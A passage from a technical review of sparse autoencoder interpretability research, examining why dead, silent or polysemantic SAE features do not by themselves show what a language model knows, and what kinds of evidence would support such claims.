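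Splitting can make features easier to interpret by separating the meanings of a mixed feature, but extra features can also introduce new mixtures. In one experiment in *Broken Latents*, an SAE with eight features was trained on data with only four independent concepts. It learned a feature for each concept, which left four spare features that should have died. Two did, but one became a duplicate and another combined two unrelated concepts that happened to occur together. All four spare features died in a tied SAE, whose encoder weights must equal its decoder directions.

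### When training can recover the true directions

According to Costa and Tolooshams, classical theory gives conditions under which training recovers the directions that generated the data, usually assuming that concepts occur independently and that their directions overlap little. Independence isn't always necessary in practice, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs that recovered 50 correlated concepts at the right L0. But a concept that occurs only when another does can still cause absorption, even in an SAE with exactly as many features as concepts.

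The requirement of little overlap is also hard to meet. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a 2003 theorem by Donoho and Elad, which applies even if the directions are known. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. If fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) concepts are present, no other equally sparse combination of directions produces the same activation. Gemma 2 2B's main activations have 2,304 dimensions, and any 32,768 directions in that space include a pair with a similarity of at least 0.02. The theorem therefore covers at most 25 concepts per token, well below the L0 of about 200 that the decoder test suggests.

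That limit is for the worst case, so recovery may still be possible above it. A 2018 result by Wu and Yu, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also cite, has a limit that grows with 1/μ² instead. With μ = 0.02, that limit is 2,500 times an unknown constant. But the result is local, meaning it shows that the correct dictionary can be better than others close to it. It does not show whether training from random weights would reach that dictionary.

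Costa and Tolooshams cite recent theoretical work on further obstacles. Cui and colleagues (2026) examined how recovery fails when too many concepts are present at once. Tang and colleagues (2025) found that the data may not determine a unique dictionary and that training can settle on a suboptimal solution. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same activations learn different features.

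The design of the SAE can also prevent it from learning the model's own directions. Costa and Tolooshams analyse tied SAEs without biases, whose directions all have length one. Suppose two concepts with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are both present with strength 1, and the SAE has learned both directions exactly. Each feature also picks up half of the other concept, so both values are 1.5 and the reconstruction is 50% too long. Training reduces this error by making the directions of features that fire together closer to perpendicular, which moves them away from the model's own directions. Biases or separate encoder weights loosen this constraint.

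In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask whether any weights could isolate a concept, regardless of how training goes. They treat a concept as a set of activations. One ReLU feature can fire on exactly that set only if a flat boundary separates the set from all other activations in the data. If activations for mild weather lie on a line between those for cold and hot weather, no single feature can isolate them. Two features can isolate them together if one fires on mild and hot weather and the other on mild and cold weather, because only mild weather makes both fire.

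Combining features in this way does not work for every concept. "Extreme weather" covers both cold and hot, and any set of ReLU features that all fire on both will also all fire on the mild weather in between. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting can reduce polysemanticity but does not always work, especially when an SAE must distinguish a narrow concept from the rest of a broader one. Even where their conditions hold, they show only that suitable weights exist, and training may still settle on a mixture with a lower loss.

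## What the three labels say about the model's own concepts

It is risky to treat an SAE feature's label as a fact about the language model, because SAE training can mix features or stop them from firing as a result of choices researchers make after the model is finished, such as dictionary size and L0. A dead feature doesn't show that the model lacks a concept, a silent feature doesn't show that the model doesn't use one, and a polysemantic feature doesn't show that the model confuses two things. Each of these inferences relies on at least one false premise.

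### Does a dead feature mean that the model lacks a concept?

Written out step by step, the inference is:

1. Every feature stands for a concept that the model might have.
2. If the model had the concept, some input would make the feature fire.
3. No input makes this feature fire.
4. Therefore, the model lacks the concept.

Only step 3 follows from the definition of "dead". Step 1 fails for any feature that has never fired, because the feature may still have roughly the random weights it started with, which don't represent anything.

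The number of dead features doesn't measure how many concepts the model lacks, because it can change while the model stays the same. On AlphaFold3, subtracting the mean activation cut the share of features that didn't fire at the start of the autoencoder's training from 98% to under 5%, without altering AlphaFold3 itself.

Dictionary size has a large effect too. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a feature as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens.

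| Features in the SAE | Share counted as dead | Number counted as dead | Number that fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 21,000 | 1.03 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 1.5 million | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 21.8 million | 11.7 million |

The number of dead features in an SAE doesn't measure how many concepts the model lacks. One SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 21,000 dead features, while another trained on the same model had almost 22 million. The SAE with the most dead features also had the most working ones.

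This argument is about counts, but a researcher might have a separate reason to link a single dead feature to a concept, such as the tokens its decoder direction promotes. The model could still have that concept even though the feature is dead, because another feature may fire on it or the dead feature's encoder weights may point the wrong way.

Death rates depend on the model because they reflect the geometry of its activations. For example, if 30% of the features in a new ReLU SAE with random weights and no centering fail to fire on 100,000 tokens, then by Simon and colleagues' formula the mean activation is about eight times as long as the vector of standard deviations. That ratio is a property of the model, but it doesn't show which concepts the model represents.

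A dead neuron, unlike a dead autoencoder feature, is part of the model. Even so, it doesn't show that the model lacks a concept, since the model may represent the concept as a direction across many other neurons.

### Concepts without a feature

The reverse case, in which the model knows a concept but the SAE has no feature for it, is easier to demonstrate because researchers can ask the model what it knows. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet in their largest SAE, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

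*Scaling Monosemanticity* searched for a concept's feature by giving the model a short prompt naming the concept and taking the five features with the highest values on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each feature based on where it fired, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. For Richard Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists" would not qualify, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" barely would.

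The 60% could be too low, because this search would miss a borough's feature if it ranked sixth or if its explanation was too general. The reconstruction can also preserve information about something that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

Whether a concept gets its own feature depends heavily on how common it is. The team checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and estimated how often each name appeared in the training text. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features that fired. For the largest SAE, that is a little under once per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that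 appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion features that fire.

This result also suggests that some of the 65% of features counted as dead may be silent features for rare concepts. A feature that fires on average once per 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example from GPT-2 small, comparing an SAE with 768 features to one with 1,536. The larger SAE had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. When the "make sure" feature fired, reconstruction error rose by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and by 0.29 in the larger one. The extra error in the smaller SAE suggests that it was missing something the model represents.

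The features an SAE learns also depend on the text used to train it. Claude's SAEs were trained on text much like Claude's own training data, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether the decisive factor in learning a feature was how often the concept appeared in the SAE's data or in the model's. The forum post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* cites a 2024 case study by Kissane and colleagues of how models refuse requests as evidence that SAEs depend heavily on their training data. A chat model may represent refusal clearly, but an SAE trained on text without refusals gains nothing from learning a feature for it.

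O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, applied this by training SAEs only on medical text. They used layer 20 activations from Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size trained on general text, and had features for narrow concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. The Gemma models were the same in both cases, so the general SAEs had probably missed some medical concepts. However, about 94% of the examples came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, so part of the improvement may come from fitting that format.

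The team also looked for missing features in the reconstruction error. If an SAE lacks a feature for some direction, that direction stays in the error whenever the concept is present, so a linear formula can partly predict the error from the activation x. The medical SAEs left less of this predictable error. However, the error can also be predictable when no feature is missing. An SAE that has every feature but makes each feature's value 10% too small leaves an error of 0.1x (if there are no biases), which is perfectly predictable from x.

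### Does a silent feature mean that the model doesn't use a concept?

This inference holds only if the corpus includes text for which the model would use the concept. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues used prompts to show that many features that are silent on one corpus fire on other inputs.

It also requires the feature to fire every time the model uses the concept, and absorption prevents this. In the earlier example, the "starts with S" feature stays off on "short" because the "short" feature also represents the first letter. If "short" were the only word starting with S in a corpus, the "starts with S" feature would be silent, even though the model represented the first letter every time.

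Absorption occurs in SAEs for image models too. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, propose measuring it with pairs of general and specific features, such as "tennis" and "tennis racket". They calculate

implication score = share of the specific feature's firings on which the general feature also fires

The score should be close to 1, since every tennis racket is related to tennis. They also describe a gradual form of absorption, in which the general feature stays on but weakens as the specific one strengthens. They detect it by calculating the rank correlation between the general feature's value and the highest value among its specific features. Grandien and colleagues found that both forms of absorption reduce the quality of the hierarchies in current SAEs.

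A slightly wrong label can cause the same mistake. One of Templeton and colleagues' features fires on misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, and also on division by zero and invalid function inputs, but not on typos in English prose. Someone who had seen it fire only on misspelled variable names might label it "typos". When it didn't fire on a badly spelled essay, they might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't detect spelling mistakes.

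How much we can infer from a feature's silence therefore depends on its sensitivity, the share of the concept's occurrences on which it fires. Suppose a passage is equally likely to contain a concept or not, and the feature never fires without the concept. If the feature's sensitivity is 95%, its silence lowers the chance that the concept is present from 50% to about 5%. If the sensitivity is 30%, the chance only falls to 41%.

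Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure, because an unbiased sample of text about a concept is difficult to generate. As a basic check, they tested the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, and it fired strongly each time.

### Does a polysemantic feature mean that the model is confused?

A polysemantic feature is not enough to show that the model confuses two things, meaning that it treats them alike when it should not. The feature's value is a single number, while the activation it comes from has hundreds or thousands, so the model may still be able to distinguish two inputs even if the feature fires on both.

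In the earlier example, an SAE feature for recipes also fired on Portuguese text, although the model represented recipes and Portuguese as perpendicular directions. A linear classifier could separate them perfectly. Retraining the SAE with more features or a higher L0 might also separate them without changing the model.

Even in the same SAE, other features may distinguish the meanings that one feature combines. If a feature fires on "bank" in both senses, a second feature for finance and a third for rivers could show which sense is meant. For the same reason, the model may handle the word correctly.

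A related mistake is to conclude that two concepts interfere with each other because their features point in similar directions. Costa and Tolooshams define the effective interference between features i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

where ρᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which both fire, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their values on those inputs. Even two features with a similarity of only 0.1 have an interference of 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.2 if they fire together on 20% of inputs with an average product of 10. The measure describes how features combine in the SAE's reconstruction, and Costa and Tolooshams caution that it doesn't by itself show whether the combination helps or harms the model's behaviour.

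Language models can confuse concepts, and superposition is one possible reason, so a polysemantic feature may be worth following up. The follow-up has to test the model, for example with questions whose answers depend on the difference between two concepts that activate the feature. If the model answers these incorrectly, and a classifier trained on its activations can't separate the concepts either, confusion is a plausible explanation.

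### Different SAEs for the same model

All three inferences assume that an SAE's features correspond to the model's concepts. If they do, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights.

The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so the features of the two SAEs first had to be matched. The Hungarian algorithm did this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

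Only 42% of features were shared between SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia 160M. In each of the nine SAEs trained on this model, about 35% of the features had no match in any of the others. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared.

These figures depend on how researchers train the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell with larger dictionaries and higher k, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier work on GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared, partly because those SAEs used ReLU and had fewer features. One of the earlier papers, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed across several layers and sparsity settings.

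Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses. They attribute the disagreement between training runs to the loss having many local minima, since each run can settle in a different one.

The same numbers can also be read more favourably. A random direction in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.15 with its best match among 32,768 others. Agreement above 0.7 for 42% of features is therefore far beyond chance, and suggests that the activations contain structure that both SAEs found.

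Gerasimov and colleagues provide more support for this view. In their 96 SAEs for GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, the average feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE, and even the unstable features covered a shared region.

Two SAEs can agree on a region but not on the features. Suppose part of the activation is (3, 4). One SAE has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and represents it with the values 3 and 4. Another has features along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and represents it with the values 5 and 0. Both reconstructions are exact. If the data don't favour either set of features, the random starting weights may determine which one an SAE learns.

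Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the regions were shared. They trained a classifier on one SAE to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well on another SAE. They also built new SAEs from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. So reproducible features are enough for good reconstruction, at least for one layer of GPT-2.

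The forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* makes a stronger claim. It compares nine Pythia 70M language models trained from different random weights, so the models differ as well as the SAEs. An SAE trained on one model fails badly on another's activations, but the post argues that the models share the same features and that each model's activation space is randomly rotated. If this is right, it is evidence that the models learned common structure. Rotation can't explain why two SAEs trained on the same model learn different features, since they share an activation space.

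### Larger dictionaries and canonical units

Even if SAEs of the same size agreed perfectly, a different dictionary size would give different features. Leask and colleagues argue that SAEs don't find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test whether the smaller SAEs were complete, they trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Adding a feature with no close match in the smaller SAE (similarity below 0.7) tended to improve reconstruction. The SAE with 1,536 features had 657 such features, or 43%. Adding any of the others tended to make reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information, so they had to replace their counterparts instead.

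To test whether features are atomic, the team trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

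The sparsity penalty can explain why large SAEs learn such combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. An SAE with six features needs two to represent a blue square, one for "blue" and one for "square". An SAE with nine features can have one for every combination, so only one has to fire. The "blue square" feature would be monosemantic, but it wouldn't correspond to a single concept in the model.

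These experiments don't rule out canonical units, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether such units exist. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the parts it finds depend on its own dictionary size, just as the original features do. Many features also had close matches in SAEs of other sizes. In one pair with a similarity of 0.99, both features fired strongly on the same inputs and promoted similar tokens.

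### Readable features in models with random weights

A feature that fits a clear description might seem certain to reflect something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on models that had learned nothing. They used five versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

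- The ordinary trained model.
- A model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size.
- A model with random weights except for its embeddings (the vectors it assigns to each token at the start) and its output weights.
- The model as it was before training.
- The trained model with random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word got a different vector each time.

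A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether each feature fired on marked tokens in a text. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for random weights were close to those for the trained model. Only the version with noisy embeddings scored near chance.

The likely reason is that random weights still preserve information about the input. Every occurrence of "cat" starts with the same vector, so it leaves a recognisable trace in later layers, and an SAE can learn a feature for it. The description "fires on cat" is then correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the model learned.

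Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many distinct tokens activate a feature. They calculated the entropy of the feature's values across tokens, which is 0 bits if the feature fires on only one token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random models, it tended to be lower and didn't show the same rise.

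Other results also limit the conclusion. Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap between trained and random models at the smallest sizes, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores of a similar kind separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They object to using average readability scores as proof that SAEs find more in trained models, but they say explicitly that they aren't claiming SAEs find nothing more.

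### What would support a claim about the model

The most direct evidence comes from changing the model's activations and observing its behavior. Templeton and colleagues did this by "clamping" features, which means holding them at chosen values while the model runs. When they clamped the code error feature to a high value on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on buggy code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. They also clamped a feature that fires on functions that perform addition, which made the model act as if other code performed addition.

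These clamping experiments show that later layers respond to a direction in a way that fits the label, but not that the model normally uses that direction. Some of the clamped values were extreme, such as ten times the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature's maximum, and could produce activations that no input would. Clamping a dead feature could also change the model's output, because clamping adds the feature's decoder direction even though the feature never fires.

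Removing a feature on tokens where it fires naturally is a better test of whether the model normally uses it, but the result can also be misleading. Because of absorption, the removal can take out more information than the feature's label suggests. If the removal changes nothing, the model may still hold the same information in another direction or layer.

Agreement across seeds and dictionary sizes makes it less likely that a feature is an accident of one training run. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should prioritize this agreement. The seeds must differ, however. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed, which may partly explain the similarities between them.

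Agreement between SAEs can't rule out errors they all make. If a low L0 favours mixing two concepts, SAEs with different seeds may all mix them. Nanda's two SAEs agreed closely on the direction of their rarest features, but that direction probably represented no concept. Disagreement also doesn't show that a feature is meaningless, since the feature for country names in Supreme Court citations was easy to interpret but had no counterpart in the other SAEs.

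A baseline from a random model shows how much of a result can be obtained without training. If features from a trained model score 0.80 on some test and those from a random model score 0.78, only the 0.02 difference could be due to training. But a low-level feature that appears in both models may still be important, because the trained model may use it. The comparison is also between averages, so it can't identify which individual features reflect training.

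Researchers who search through many features need to control for false positives. If someone tests 32,768 features for a link with positive film reviews and no feature has one, about 1,600 will still pass the usual 5% significance test. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) addresses this with Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that gives each feature an artificial decoy whose values have the same correlations with the other features but no link of their own to the labels.

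Enkhbayar fitted one classifier to the features and decoys together, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Each feature j then gets the score

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

where βⱼ is the classifier's weight for the feature and β̃ⱼ its weight for the decoy. A feature with no link to the labels is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least t therefore estimates how many useless ones win by at least t. The method selects the features with Wⱼ ≥ t, where t is the smallest value for which

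(1 + number with Wⱼ ≤ −t) ÷ (number with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

For an SAE on Pythia 70M, this method selected 129 of the 512 features with the highest average values. At most 11 features can have scored below their decoys by the same margin, because a twelfth would have pushed the ratio above 0.1.

The 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these particular 129 features could be false findings. The limit also holds only if the decoys match the features' true distribution. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, although SAE values are never negative and are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, which excluded nearly all the rare ones.

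Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the 383 features that the method didn't select as noise or spurious correlations. A feature for dates could be real but unrelated to whether a review is positive. Selection also doesn't show that the model uses a feature, because the test measures how features relate to the labels and never changes the model's activations.

All four kinds of evidence start from a feature that someone has found, so they are better at showing that a model has a concept than that it lacks one. To test whether a concept is absent, it makes more sense to start with the model's behaviour. Claude 3 Sonnet listed all the London boroughs when asked, which showed that it knew them regardless of which features the SAE contained. If it had failed, researchers would still have had to rule out a badly worded question, and then check whether a classifier trained on the model's activations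 could recognise each borough.
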